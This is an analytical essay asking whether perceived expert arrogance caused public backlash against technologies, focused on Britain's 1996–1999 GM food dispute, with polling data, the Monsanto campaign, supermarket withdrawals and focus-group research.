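# Public backlash when technical experts seem dismissive: GM food, nanotechnology, citizens' juries and AI

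## What dismissiveness, backlash and public engagement mean here

New technologies sometimes meet strong public opposition. The usual example is the British dispute of the late 1990s over GM food, which is made from organisms whose genes have been altered by genetic engineering. A common explanation is that scientists, companies and officials hardened the opposition by dismissing people's concerns. Governments and research funders concluded that they should talk with the public earlier, and listen. The same worry has since arisen about nanotechnology, outdoor experiments in geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and AI.

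The explanation that dismissive experts provoke backlash is plausible, but it is harder to test than it seems, partly because people use its main terms loosely. "Backlash" can mean anything from a riot to a poll showing public pessimism, and "arrogance" can mean anything from a sneering remark to a safety test with a narrow scope.

### Backlash and unease

Backlash here means a visible rise in opposition to a technology. An outsider can date it and often count it. Examples are a share of opponents that grows from one poll to the next, a boycott, a protest, a company withdrawing a product and a new legal limit. Unease is weaker and much more common. People may doubt a technology and distrust the firms behind it but still buy it. If most people in a single poll say they worry about a technology, that counts as unease.

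The sociologist Brian Wynne argued in *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (2006) that much of what officials took for trust was people depending reluctantly on expert institutions because they had no real alternative. He saw plenty of ambivalence "without mobilized dissent" long before the British scandal over mad-cow disease (BSE) broke in 1996, and he calls the idea that the public trusted scientists until then a "creation myth". If he is right, a backlash may bring old doubts into the open without many people changing their minds, and an account of it should explain why the doubts surfaced when they did.

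Public silence is hard to interpret. Lord Winston, a scientist who chaired the Lords science committee, told the House of Lords (2001) that objectors had sent members many letters before a vote on stem cell research, and that nobody wrote to complain afterwards. He took this as a sign that objections shrink once someone explains the issues clearly. But people may also have stopped writing because the vote was over.

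### Three ways to dismiss a concern

Perceived dismissiveness is the public's impression that experts, companies or officials do not take its concerns seriously, whether or not the impression is fair. Evidence for it therefore has to come from what people tell pollsters and interviewers about how experts treated them. People may feel ignored even when experts are courteous, and scornful remarks do not count if the public never heard them.

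The plainest form of dismissiveness is contempt for the public's competence. Wynne traces its modern version to the fight over nuclear power in the 1970s, when scientists began to contrast the "real" risk, which they calculated, with the "perceived" risk that frightened lay people. They complained that the public feared the routine emissions of a power station more than driving a car. Stirling (2012) noted in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* that prominent experts still question whether ordinary people have the right, or even the ability, to engage with complex technical issues.

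Experts can also rule the public's questions out of scope without being rude. They do this through framing, the choice of which questions a debate or risk assessment may consider. In Wynne's account of the nuclear case, the official definition of risk covered human deaths from the radiation that plants release in routine operation. It left out illness, uranium mining, long-term waste, nuclear weapons, civil liberties and the number of plants the country would end up with. Someone who objected on any of those grounds got an answer, perhaps a correct one, to a question they had not asked. Stirling makes a similar point about genetically modified organisms. He argues that much of that controversy is about what counts as harm: damage to health, to rural livelihoods, to indigenous food cultures, or the concentration of seed patents in a few hands. A regulator who asks which option would be best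 may reach a very different answer from one who asks whether a product is "not worse than current worst practice".

A third way is to consult people after the decision. In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process* (1989), Fiorino, then an adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency, wrote that public participation in risk policy often comes too late and serves merely to identify likely opponents. The proposed remedy is upstream engagement, held early in research, before products exist and commitments are fixed. *Open Engagement* (Marris and Rose, 2010) connects it to what David Collingridge in 1980 called the dilemma of control. Early in a technology's life, people could still change it cheaply but cannot foresee its effects. By the time they can see the effects, change has become slow and expensive. Upstream engagement takes place while change is still cheap, but people asked that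 early have little that is definite to judge.

An institution can fix one of these faults and keep the rest. Officials might run a polite, well-informed consultation about a product they have already decided to approve, and discuss only its safety. Many participants could still think it was a sham.

### The deficit model and its critics

Much of this behaviour rests on what social scientists call the deficit model, the assumption that people oppose a technology because they lack knowledge of it and that information will win them over. In 1985 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published *The Public Understanding of Science*, a report that made better communication a cause for the whole profession. Surveys then seemed to support the assumption. In one that Gregory describes, over a third of respondents believed that the Sun goes round the Earth, and 46 per cent did not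 know whether DNA had to do with stars, rocks, computers or living things. Wynne recalls that, during the GM dispute, European surveys found that more than 30 per cent of the public appeared to believe that only GM tomatoes contain genes. Many scientists concluded that no informed person could object to GM crops.

The formal break came in 2000, when the House of Lords Select Committee on Science and Technology published *Science and Society*. Lord Jenkin of Roding, who chaired the inquiry, told the Lords a year later that the committee had found a "crisis of trust" in what scientists said, despite a large public appetite for popular science. It concluded that people who seem to reject science may be objecting to the way experts reduce a public issue to a scientific one, which "distorts or excludes other legitimate concerns". It called for "a new mood of dialogue" in place of one-way instruction,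 and for openness in place of secrecy. The government accepted almost all of the 26 recommendations. Times Higher Education welcomed the end of the deficit model that year. By October, the science minister and the director of the Wellcome Trust, a large medical charity, were more cautious, writing in the Office of Science and Technology and the Wellcome Trust's *Science and the Public* (2000) that the model was "less relevant today".

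At a seminar recorded in the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Science and Society* (2003), Lord Jenkin called the old approach "demeaning and condescending". But he did not want to give the public a veto, and warned that forbidding research until the public expressly supported it would be "retrograde and repressive". Others still largely held to the old approach. In the 2001 debate, Lord Winston thanked the committee for a most important report and, a few minutes later, told the House that scientists needed to do much more to explain their role.

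Wynne writes about slips of that kind. He argues that institutions publicly abandoned the deficit model and then kept reviving it. Originally, they assumed that people did not know the scientific facts. In the later versions he lists, they assumed that people lacked trust, which more information and transparency would restore; that people did not understand how science works, and so demanded certainty; that people failed to see that "real" science bears no responsibility for its applications; and that people did not know the benefits. His main example of the claim that people demand certainty comes from Robert May, then the government's chief scientific adviser, who complained of "an erroneous expectation that life can be 'risk-free'". Wynne says this claim is largely unsupported by evidence. In the fieldwork he cites, which used open questions instead of fixed survey answers, people took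 it for granted that science would miss things. They typically did not ask for the innovation to stop. They wanted experts to admit the limits of their knowledge, a plan for surprises with someone answerable for it, and a say over the purposes behind the technology.

Wynne's argument about a habit of mind is strong but has some weak points. He was one of the two specialist advisers to the Lords inquiry, so he was not a neutral observer. He gives telling quotations but does not count how often institutions fell back on the deficit model and how often they did not. Interviews with open questions bring out people's reasons well but cannot show how many people hold them. His list is also so broad that almost any attempt to explain something to the public fits under one of its headings. Transparency, which he files under the second version, was among the remedies the Lords committee proposed.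 Still, Stilgoe, Lock and Wilsdon, who had run engagement exercises themselves, later came to a similar view. In *Why should we promote public engagement with science?* (2014), they wrote that deficit models they had thought dead "are continually reinvented".

A more serious reply is that some public beliefs about technology are false and politically important, and that critics of the deficit model tend to overlook them. Wynne never denied that people lack scientific knowledge, but he denied that this explains their opposition, and he lists "misinforming media" among the "convenient scapegoats" that institutions blame. American evidence on GM food challenges his argument. When the International Food Information Council surveyed Americans in 2018, 85 per cent of those who avoided GM food gave human health as a reason and 43 per cent the environment, although scientific reviews have found no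 reliable evidence that GM food harms the people who eat it. Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported in 2019 that the most extreme opponents of GM food scored lowest on tests of science and genetics but rated their own knowledge highest. In 2026 the Royal Society, revisiting its 1985 report, wrote that misinformation had also interfered with how the public saw vaccine safety, climate change and 5G networks.

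These findings show that ignorance and opposition go together among some Americans, but not which comes first. A person who already distrusts a seed company may believe the worst about its products for that reason, and correcting the belief would then not reduce the distrust. Wynne's flat statement that ignorance is not a cause of mistrust also goes beyond his evidence. The deficit model predicts that opposition falls when people learn the facts, which researchers can check case by case. The prediction may hold when opposition rests on a rumour about tumours and fail when it rests on an objection to patents.

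### What engagement is for

Public engagement covers any organised way of involving the public in discussion of a technology, from written consultations to panels such as citizens' juries, in which a small group of lay people hears evidence over several days and delivers a verdict. Marris and Rose distinguish three reasons for supporting it. The normative reason is that engagement is right in itself, because citizens are entitled to a part in decisions that affect them, and their taxes often pay for the research. The substantive reason is that it improves decisions, because the people who will live with a technology raise questions that researchers miss. The instrumental reason is that it reduces conflict, builds trust and makes the innovation easier to introduce.

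Stirling explains that each reason for engagement has its own test of success. Someone who values engagement for its own sake will judge whether the process was open, accessible and accountable. Someone who wants better decisions will judge the results against widely shared aims, such as health or a cleaner environment. Someone who wants acceptance will look at whether the public accepted the technology, though whether that is good depends on whether the technology deserved it. Opponents can also use engagement instrumentally, as a platform for their views.

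Suppose a panel spots a flaw in a new crop and the developer fixes it, but shoppers still refuse to buy the crop. Engagement has improved the crop without winning public acceptance. Now suppose officials ignore the panel's report, but polls show growing support. Anyone whose goal was acceptance can call the exercise a success, but the panel members can fairly say that officials used them.

Many exercises never settle which test applies. Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues interviewed professionals who work on participation in environmental policy and found that their reasons for it varied and could conflict, though instrumental and legalistic reasons dominated. Weingart, Joubert and Connoway (2021), in *Public engagement with science*, found that talk of "engagement" in the leading science communication journals had grown vaguer. Stilgoe and colleagues, who support engagement, concede that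 its advocates could be accused of over-promising, and that institutions can use it to win trust for an approach they have already chosen. A few critics reject engagement outright. Bill Durodié, a researcher at King's College London, told the 2003 seminar that public dialogue marginalises scientific expertise, patronises the public and lets those in authority deflect blame.

### Three questions, and what each needs for an answer

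Whether perceived arrogance caused the opposition, and whether engagement changed what the public thought or what was decided, are questions about cause. Knowing the sequence of events is not enough to answer them, because the answers depend on what would have happened otherwise. Nobody can observe that, so answering them requires a comparison with a case that closely approximates it.

Testing whether experts' arrogance caused a backlash would require seeing the same technology introduced by humbler experts. The nearest substitutes are other countries, technologies and moments in which experts behaved differently, or behaved just as badly without provoking a backlash. Wynne finds the same institutional habits in nuclear power, pesticides, food irradiation, vaccines and waste incineration over several decades, but grants that medical genetics had met little open hostility by 2006 under much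 the same conditions. If dismissiveness was nearly constant, it cannot by itself explain why one technology met a backlash and another did not. It may be one cause among several, or it may create unease that needs some further trigger to become a backlash. Opposition can also make experts seem dismissive, because people who already oppose a product are quicker to hear arrogance in an expert's reassurance.

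Whether engagement changed participants' opinions and whether it changed wider public opinion are separate questions, because very few people take part and the rest of the country may never hear of the event. For participants, researchers need to ask the same questions before and after, and ideally also ask similar people who did not take part, because the news may change everyone's views in the meantime. For the wider public, they need polls that began before the engagement, or a comparable place where no engagement took place.

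A change in decisions is perhaps the hardest effect of public engagement to prove, though it is the easiest to claim. At the 2003 seminar, the organisers of a 1999 consensus conference on radioactive waste and two members of its 16-person lay panel reported that government and industry policy had since come to reflect many of the panel's recommendations. The panel may have influenced policy, but it may also have recommended what officials already had in mind, or both may have been responding to the same events. Showing influence requires knowing what the decision-makers intended before the panel met and finding at least one point on which they then did something else.

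## How opposition to GM food grew in Britain, 1996 to 1999

The first whole food made from a GM crop reached British shops in February 1996 and sold well. It was a tomato purée from the British company Zeneca, based on research by Don Grierson, a plant biologist at the University of Nottingham whose team had found how to slow the softening of ripe fruit. Sainsbury's announced the launch in a press release. The tins were labelled as containing GM tomatoes, leaflets explained the process, and ordinary purée stood on the same shelf. Goddard (1998), in *A puree genius at his work*, reported that both cost 29p, but the GM tin held 170 grams and the ordinary one 142. Shoppers had bought 1.6 million GM tins by July 1998, and in some stores they outsold the ordinary purée.

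Grierson credited the label, telling Goddard that the issue was people's "right to know" and had little to do with safety. The timing may also have helped. Goddard noted that the launch, at the height of the protests against a new road at Newbury, seemed to catch environmental campaigners off guard.

A month after the launch the health minister, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain illness, and that beef from cattle with BSE was the most likely source. Officials had earlier told consumers that BSE would not affect them. That autumn American GM soya began arriving. The chemical company Monsanto had given the beans a gene that let them survive its weedkiller, Roundup. American farmers and processors mixed them with the ordinary crop, and soya went into about 60 per cent of processed food. *The 'Great GM Food Debate'*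 (Durant and Lindsey, 2000), a study of press and broadcast coverage for the Lords science committee, argued that the soya changed the issue for shoppers. Until then they had chosen whether to buy a few labelled products, but most would soon be eating an unknown number of unlabelled ones, "whether they liked it or not".

Accounts differ on who was responsible for mixing GM and conventional crops. Arthur (1998), in *It's hard to swallow*, blamed farmers and processors, who wanted to avoid the cost of separation, and thought that Monsanto took the blame because it owned the technology. Chataway and Tait (2000), in *Monsanto Monograph*, a study based partly on interviews with the company's managers, found that Monsanto had decided early on not to segregate the crops and had encouraged the World Trade Organization to make Europe accept unlabelled GM produce. One manager protested that "we don't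 trade the beans, we sell seed".

The British public encountered the GM purée and the GM soya within a few months of each other and reacted differently. The obvious explanation is that people had no choice about the soya, and Grierson, who had every reason to want GM food to succeed, said that Monsanto's soya had left people "outraged". But the purée also gave shoppers more for their money, while the benefits of the soya went to farmers.

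### What the regulator could consider

People who objected to the soya or to GM crops in general soon had to deal with the regulatory system. The Environmental Protection Act 1990, which put a European directive into British law, made the Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE) responsible for assessing the release of GM organisms. A separate committee advised on novel foods. ACRE assessed each crop separately for possible direct harm to human health or the environment. The system's designers considered this precautionary because companies had to look for possible hazards before anyone had evidence of them.

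For *From Bio to Nano*, Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues interviewed ten people in 2004 who had been involved in the development of GM crops or the arguments about them. One of them, John Beringer, a former chair of ACRE, said it was easy to approve a single crop but much harder to judge the combined effect of many. His example was an oilseed rape that resists insects. If farmers grow it on a small part of the country's land, insect numbers fall a little, birds lose a little food, and the effect is probably acceptable. If every farm grows crops like it, "suddenly the impact is enormous". He asked, "Where is the mechanism to put it all together?" Inserted genes raised the same difficulty, because the first applicant had only its own gene to consider, but the fourth had to consider how its gene might combine with three others already in the fields. Beringer left ACRE before it had settled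 how to handle this.

Julie Hill, a former member of the Advisory Committee on Releases to the Environment (ACRE), said the committee attached such strict conditions to field trials that the results could not show what would happen at commercial scale. It then had to make what she called "an almost impossible leap" from the trials to commercial farming.

Other objections fell outside ACRE's remit. According to Kearnes and colleagues, people thought that government and companies had already made the decisions, that GM food was unnatural and would reduce their choice, and that a few corporations would control the food supply. ACRE also had no procedure for asking whether anyone needed the crop. Officials responded with assurances about safety, and the debate came to be about safety even when people had other objections. Even Greenpeace argued in those terms. Its chief scientist, Doug Parr,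 conceded that values motivated some of its campaigning but insisted that its official position was about "scientific risks".

Beringer thought the committee was the best mechanism available for safety, but resented how ministers used it. He said they wanted "a system that relieved them of having to make decisions". In March 1999 he told MPs that his committee should stick to science and leave ethics to Parliament. That division is sensible, but it requires Parliament or another body to consider the ethics, and no such body had a regular part in approvals.

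These interviews took place years after the dispute, and the team included Brian Wynne, a well-known critic of expert institutions. But Beringer and Hill were describing the limits of a system they had helped to run, which makes their evidence harder to discount.

The interviews also suggest that campaign groups did not create the opposition. Greenpeace drew attention to the first soya shipment in 1996 but then did not know what to do next. Friends of the Earth took up the issue only in 1998, when the bird charity RSPB and the government's wildlife adviser, English Nature, raised the possible effects on wildlife. This question fitted the official categories, and it led the government to set up farm-scale trials. Kearnes and colleagues conclude that the national groups were mostly responding to existing unease, although the researchers base this partly on their own experience of the campaigns.

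### Monsanto's campaign and its polls

In June 1998 Monsanto began a £1 million campaign of full-page advertisements in British newspapers with well-off and influential readers. In one, the company wrote that food biotechnology was a matter of opinions and that it believed readers "should hear them all". The campaign also gave the address of Greenpeace's website. Within days, the Prince of Wales joined the debate with an article in the Daily Telegraph warning that nobody knew the long-term consequences. In *Counter-spun*, the columnist George Monbiot (1998) compared the debate to discussing the stable door after the horse had gone, and argued that it was pointless when the company would go ahead whatever people said.

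Environmental groups and members of the public complained about Monsanto's advertisements to the Advertising Standards Authority, which upheld four complaints and rejected nine in August 1999. Monsanto had claimed 20 years of safety testing but could document only 16. It had also wrongly implied that Britain had approved its GM potatoes and tomatoes. Monsanto (1999) apologised and said it had perhaps taken too little account of "the difference in culture between the UK and the USA".

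Meanwhile Monsanto had commissioned its own polling from Stan Greenberg, who had also worked for Bill Clinton and Tony Blair. Greenpeace obtained his findings and released them in November 1998. They showed that 51 per cent of the British public found GM food unacceptable that autumn. Reports disagree about the earlier figure. The biotechnology news service BioWorld gave 38 per cent for October 1997, while *Document leak hits Monsanto* (1998), published by the farming news service FWi, gave 35. Arthur put opposition at 44 per cent just before the advertisements appeared. BioWorld had reported the same figure in May 1998 for a different question, about the term "genetic modification", so he may have combined the two. Opposition rose on any of these figures, and the share of the public who were extremely negative grew from a fifth to about a third.

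Many people concluded that the campaign had backfired. Arthur thought that it had drawn shoppers' attention to GM food already on the shelves, which is plausible, but the polling cannot show that the campaign backfired. Negative feelings about the term "genetic modification" had risen from 36 to 44 per cent in the seven months before the campaign, and reached 50 per cent by September. At the earlier pace they would have reached between 48 and 49 per cent anyway, and the remaining point or two is smaller than the usual error in a poll. Other events could also account for it, including the Prince's article, English Nature's call in July for a three-year moratorium on commercial planting, and a television programme in August about GM potatoes. The advertisements may even have slowed the rise, and ruling that out would require a comparable group who never saw them.

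Greenberg found that support for GM food was growing among the campaign's intended audience of MPs, civil servants and what he called the "socio-economic elite". This may suggest that the advertisements worked, but he linked Monsanto's partial recovery among these groups to its work with retailers, so the finding does not show that the advertisements succeeded.

The leaked documents contain better evidence that official reassurance had stopped working. edie's *Leaked memo shows “collapse of public support” for GM crops* quotes Greenberg's remark that telling people British food safety agencies had approved the seed reduced support for Monsanto's products in earlier focus groups. Focus groups are small, and he did not explain the reaction, but he wrote elsewhere that the public had not recovered its faith in the food safety system since the beef crisis.

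Retailers were angry too. Greenberg's team interviewed senior staff at six leading chains in late September 1998. One complained that Monsanto had "foisted" the products on them. Another summed up the message to the public as "Here it is, lump it." They believed the company had left them to win people over, and Greenberg warned that the retailers were now open to a moratorium.

### The Pusztai affair and the press storm

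The potatoes in the August television programme were experimental and not sold in shops. Arpad Pusztai, a food scientist at the Rowett Institute in Scotland, had fed them to rats and said on ITV's *World in Action* that the potatoes had damaged the animals' immune systems. He announced this before the work had been peer-reviewed or published, and the institute suspended him for doing so.

The affair returned to the news six months later, on 12 February 1999, when the Guardian printed a letter supporting Pusztai from some 20 scientists, arranged by an environmental organisation. The Independent announced that the "GM food critic is vindicated", although other scientists had still seen no published results. Several scientists held a press conference in Westminster to ask for an independent evaluation. Tom Sanders, professor of nutrition at King's College London, then severely criticised Pusztai's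 work in the Independent. Express & Star (2021) described the research as flawed but added that "the damage was done".

Durant and Lindsey think the letter was a trigger, and that another event might have had the same effect. The press had been heading towards a confrontation for weeks. William Hague, the leader of the Opposition, had called for a moratorium, ending a long agreement between the parties on biotechnology. The Daily Mail opened an official campaign against GM food on 6 February, and the Independent on Sunday followed a day later. For eight to ten days after the letter appeared, GM food led the national news. Greenpeace dumped four tonnes of soya outside 10 Downing Street, and the Mirror called Blair "The Prime Monster" for saying that he ate GM food and thought it safe.

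Durant and Lindsey's team coded newspaper articles from January to June 1999 to find out what had driven the coverage. Political journalists wrote about a third of the news stories, while specialist science reporters wrote no more than 15 per cent in any phase. In January a quarter of the articles on GM food also mentioned BSE or a related subject. The papers that printed alarming headlines were the ones campaigning against GM food, whether broadsheet or tabloid, and they included the Guardian and the Independent on Sunday. Durant and Lindsey doubt that editors would have campaigned unless they expected readers to agree. They think newspapers and public opinion influenced each other, which fits Greenberg's polls, where opposition had passed half before the media storm began.

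### The shops and the European Union pull back

The frozen food chain Iceland had stopped using GM ingredients in its own-brand products in May 1998. Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's announced in March 1999 that they would do the same. A few weeks later, The Independent's *Tesco isolated over policy on GM foods* reported that Tesco, the largest chain, was alone among the big chains in its policy. On 27 April, Tesco and the food manufacturer Unilever both gave up GM ingredients, and Tesco agreed to work with Greenpeace to find other suppliers. Nestlé, Cadbury and Northern Foods followed within a fortnight. *Supermarkets raise resistance to GM produce* (Houchin, 1999) reported that by December GM ingredients were hard to find in any own-brand product.

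Shops stopped selling even the GM tomato purée, although it had always been labelled as GM and had at one point accounted for half of purée sales at Safeway and Sainsbury's. Good labelling had apparently protected it only while other GM food was uncontroversial.

These withdrawals count as backlash in the strict sense, but only a minority of shoppers insisted on them. A Tesco survey found that one in four customers wanted GM products removed, while the great majority wanted a choice, according to FWi's *Now Big Guns say No to GM*. Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers had demanded the change. When the peers asked how many, it said a rather small percentage, though even fewer had asked for GM food, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets*. Chains had little reason to keep selling GM products to the indifferent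 majority when they had no benefit to advertise and a rival was promising to be GM-free.

Other European governments were also pulling back from GM products. During 1998 the European Commission gave way to member states and promised clearer labelling and new directives on GM organisms. In June 1999 several member states, including France and Denmark, declared that they would block new approvals until the European Union had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products, which led to an unofficial halt that lasted for years. Monsanto's managers had already complained to Chataway and Tait that only nine products had passed through the European system, compared with 30 in the United States, and that political pressure on national governments kept those governments from deciding anything.

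### What ministers, scientists and Monsanto said

Throughout these months, defenders of GM food made remarks that their critics could quote against them. In February 1999 Blair complained in the Daily Telegraph of "two weeks of misinformation". Janet Bainbridge, who chaired the government's advisory committee on novel foods, told MPs in March that the debate had "been and gone", while supermarkets were abandoning GM food. Jack Cunningham, the minister who coordinated GM policy, blamed "media hysteria" in evidence to MPs on 27 April, a few hours before Tesco and Unilever announced their bans. In May it emerged that Blair had told the Cabinet that the media gave huge space to anything that "fed the hysteria". He also called the leaders of the opposition to GM food "ayatollahs", which, according to *Genetically Modified Food Debate* (Maclean's, 1999), evidently provoked the Prince of Wales into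 a second attack that June.

Most of these remarks were about journalists and campaigners, and some had a basis in fact. The Guardian had wrongly reported that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, controlled the patent on a gene in Pusztai's potatoes. A listener could have agreed with the remarks without feeling insulted, but a shopper who shared the campaigners' worries could easily feel that she was being called hysterical. The official tone also varied. Jeff Rooker, a minister at the agriculture department, admitted in February 1999 that the failure to separate GM crops was causing serious problems for consumers.

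The harshest of these words came in 1999, after opposition in Greenberg's polls had passed 50 per cent, so they cannot explain the rise up to that point. Some of the most revealing language was not public, so people could not have reacted to it at the time. A Monsanto manager told Chataway and Tait that regulators existed to advise politicians, and not to "tell a risk vacuous public whether products are safe". The phrase shows what at least one person in the company thought of the British public.

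Monsanto was slow to change. *In spring the US giant was sure its GM technology was unbeatable* (Vidal, 1999) quotes its chief executive, Robert Shapiro, predicting that "scientific proof should win over reluctant and skeptical consumers". In July 1999 Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, which had put more than $100 million into GM crop research, told Monsanto's board to admit that it did not have all the answers. He also urged the company to give up the sterile-seed technology that campaigners called "Terminator", which would stop farmers from saving seed. Shapiro agreed to give up the technology on 4 October. By then Deutsche Bank had advised investors to sell, and Monsanto's share price had fallen by about a third in a year.

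The same week, he told a Greenpeace conference in London by video link that Monsanto had "irritated and antagonized more people than we have persuaded". Its confidence in the technology had widely come across, "and understandably so", as "condescension or indeed arrogance". The company had thought its job was to persuade, he said, and "too often we forgot to listen".

Chief executives rarely say this in front of their opponents, and it is good evidence that people inside Monsanto had come to see the company's manner as part of the problem. It is weaker evidence of what had turned the public against GM food, because Shapiro had no new data on that, and a company in trouble may find it easier to apologise for its tone than for its product. His faith in the product "remained absolute", according to *The Pharmageddon Riddle* (Specter, 2000). Lord Melchett, who ran Greenpeace in Britain, replied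 that Greenpeace would gladly work with Monsanto if the company gave up agricultural biotechnology and turned to organic farming.

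## Did expert arrogance cause the opposition to GM food?

Shapiro's apology suggests a simple explanation for the backlash, that experts and companies talked down to people, who then turned against GM food. Others blamed BSE, the lack of benefit to shoppers, campaigners and the press, moral objections to altering genes, or fear of a few large companies. These explanations overlap. For example, BSE may have hurt GM food because officials had been wrong about the safety of beef, or because they had sounded so sure of it. To separate the explanations, we would need to know what people outside the campaigns thought, and whether opposition was strongest in the places and years in which each proposed cause was strongest.

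### What people outside the campaigns said

Marris, Wynne and colleagues (2001) reported the PABE study, which the European Commission paid for, in *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe*. From September 1998 to the autumn of 1999 they held 55 focus group sessions, eleven each in Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. They recruited groups they expected to disagree with one another, and left out members of environmental organisations. They also interviewed officials, scientists, company staff and campaigners about what the public thought, to compare their beliefs with what people said in the focus groups.

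Participants knew little genetics and readily admitted it, but they reasoned from other things they knew. They knew that bees fly from field to field, and they had seen people at work ignore rules that looked sound on paper. Mostly they drew on how the institutions in charge of new technologies had handled BSE, asbestos and pesticides. They expected GM crops to bring surprises too, and they wanted to know why anyone needed the crops, who would gain, whether anyone was watching for long-term effects and who would be responsible for any damage.

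The evidence closest to the arrogance claim came when moderators showed the groups a typical safety statement from a government regulator. Participants regularly objected to the phrase saying that there was no scientific evidence of harm, because "no evidence of harm" is not the same as "evidence of no harm". Some thought the phrase dishonest. Marris and colleagues write that people found such statements arrogant and disconcerting, but this is their own summary, and they do not count how many participants put it that way.

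The groups did not demand zero risk. One participant called doubt "constructive", because without questions nobody would run any tests. They were annoyed that the institutions denied an uncertainty that all the participants took for granted. Companies that claimed to be feeding the poor irritated them in a similar way. They thought it legitimate for a company to seek profit, as long as governments kept it in check, but resented it when a company pretended to have some other motive.

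The researchers then compared these discussions with ten beliefs about the public that they had repeatedly heard from officials and people in industry. They call the beliefs myths because people passed them on without checking them. Campaign groups also held many of these beliefs.

| Common belief about the public | What the focus groups suggested |
|---|---|
| Ignorance of science is the root of the problem | People knew little genetics, but their main concerns did not rest on false beliefs about it |
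| People are either for or against GM organisms | Most were ambivalent and argued on both sides |
| People accept medical uses and refuse food uses | They did prefer medical uses, partly because they thought testing and information were better there, but had doubts about some of them |
| Europeans are selfish towards the poor in developing countries | They liked the aim of feeding the hungry but doubted that companies would pursue it |
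| People want labels so that they can choose | They also wanted to trace any harm, to boycott products and to see that companies had nothing to hide |
| People wrongly think GM organisms unnatural | They did call them unnatural, but said the same of pesticides and some conventional breeding |
| BSE destroyed people's trust in regulators | They saw BSE as typical of how institutions behave |
| People demand zero risk | They took risk for granted and objected when experts denied uncertainty |
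| Opposition comes from "other", ethical or political, factors | Their ethical objections were bound up with their judgements about risk |
| The media manipulate a passive public | They criticised the media and allowed for the bias of each source |

One example shows how the first belief spread. When Europeans were asked in a 1999 survey whether only GM tomatoes contain genes, 35 per cent answered correctly, 35 per cent answered incorrectly and 30 per cent did not know. The researchers often heard that 70 per cent of the public believed the false statement, twice the true share. Even adding those who did not know would give only 65 per cent.

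Marris and colleagues concede that they simplified officials' thinking by picking out the beliefs their groups contradicted. The groups also cannot show how many people in each country held a view. Wynne had been making similar arguments for years, so readers may wonder how much the team's expectations shaped its findings. As a precaution, at least two researchers analysed each transcript separately, and the team presented early results to participants in some groups for comment.

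### Similar complaints in calm and heated countries

The team had expected the five countries to differ. When they designed the project at the end of 1996, France had plenty of GM research and no public controversy, and they chose it partly to find out why. By the time they ran the groups, France and Britain had the fiercest disputes of the five, while Germany, chosen for its long and heated debate, was comparatively quiet. Spain stayed fairly calm throughout, and the Italian dispute grew mainly in 1999 and 2000. Yet people in all five countries raised much the same points. British participants also raised much the same points in the first full round of groups, in January 1999, as in the second, between September and November, despite the press storm in February.

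If Spaniards and Britons both complained that experts denied uncertainty, perceived arrogance cannot by itself explain why British supermarkets removed GM food from their shelves while Spanish farmers went on to grow GM maize. The researchers argue that a controversy depends mainly on mobilisation: how many people are able and willing to act, whether events give them an occasion, and whether organised groups support them. They had already suggested in their 1997 proposal that public silence might mean that people saw no point in protesting.

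But similar arguments do not imply similar levels of opposition. The Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, covered GM food in 1996 and 1999. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) reproduces the results, and the table shows them beside the focus group team's view of each country's dispute.

| Country | Opposed in 1996 | Opposed in 1999 | Public dispute, 1997 to 2000 |
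|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 33% | 53% | Fierce |
| France | 46% | 65% | Fierce |
| Italy | 39% | 51% | Grew late |
| Spain | 20% | 30% | Mild |
| Germany | 44% | 51% | Mild, after an earlier heated debate |

Opposition rose most in the two countries with the fiercest disputes. Marris and colleagues conclude that public perceptions and public controversy have no direct relationship, but they recorded which arguments people used in their groups, not how many people found each one decisive. Some people may have had the same doubts in 1996 and 1999 but come to oppose GM food only once newspapers and shops were treating it as a scandal.

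The method may also partly explain the similarity, because moderators in every country followed a common plan and used the same kinds of prompt. The team considered this explanation but rejected it as the main one. The Spanish groups were all in Catalonia and the German ones all in Baden-Württemberg, so neither set can represent the whole country.

According to Marris and colleagues, Monsanto ran a fairly extensive advertising campaign in Germany and France in 1998, as well as in Britain. Opposition rose by 7 points in Germany and by 19 in France. If the advertising had a strong effect of its own, the two increases should have been more similar, though Germans had argued about GM food for a decade and fewer of them may have been open to persuasion either way.

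### BSE as a rival explanation

Many people who doubted that expert arrogance was to blame pointed to BSE. *Just Food* summarises a comparison of European and American regulation by the researchers Lynch and Vogel, who argued that the BSE scandal had opened a "political window" for opposition to new food technology, and that nothing similar had happened in the United States. The Wilson Quarterly's *Regulating 'Frankenfoods'* describes a similar argument by Moore, a public policy scholar, who attributed much of Europe's resistance to a loss of confidence in science after events not directly linked to genetic engineering.

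Neither the timing nor the differences between countries fit BSE as the sole cause. The scandal broke in March 1996 and was centred on Britain, but when Eurobarometer surveyed people that autumn, a third of Britons opposed GM food, compared with 69 per cent of people in Austria, 58 per cent in Sweden and 57 per cent in Denmark. None of those three countries had been through anything like the British crisis. British shoppers also kept buying the GM tomato purée for more than two years after the government's announcement.

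People in the focus groups often brought up BSE. They described it as a particularly clear example of how regulators behave, rather than as the moment when they stopped trusting them, and thought officials had learnt nothing from it. In their view, beef and GM food were linked because institutions had claimed to know more than they could. On that reading, BSE is partly evidence for the arrogance claim, because the scandal had taught people to distrust official certainty. This would also help explain why reassurance worked so badly in the late 1990s, including in Monsanto's own focus groups.

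The ESRC Global Environmental Change Programme's *The politics of GM food* (1999) made a similar connection at the height of the dispute. It discussed BSE and GM food together, and blamed regulators' narrow remit and officials' mistaken view of the public. It drew partly on work at the same Lancaster University centre that led the focus group study, so it adds little independent support.

### Foods that did nothing for the shopper

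George Gaskell, a social psychologist at the London School of Economics who led much of the analysis of the Eurobarometer surveys on biotechnology, thought experts wrongly assumed that everyone could see the benefits of GM food, and therefore that opponents must be exaggerating the risks. *GM foods and the misperception of risk perception* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2004) first describes group discussions in ten European countries, where people kept asking what GM food was for when the shops were already full. It then tests the idea on answers to the 1999 survey.

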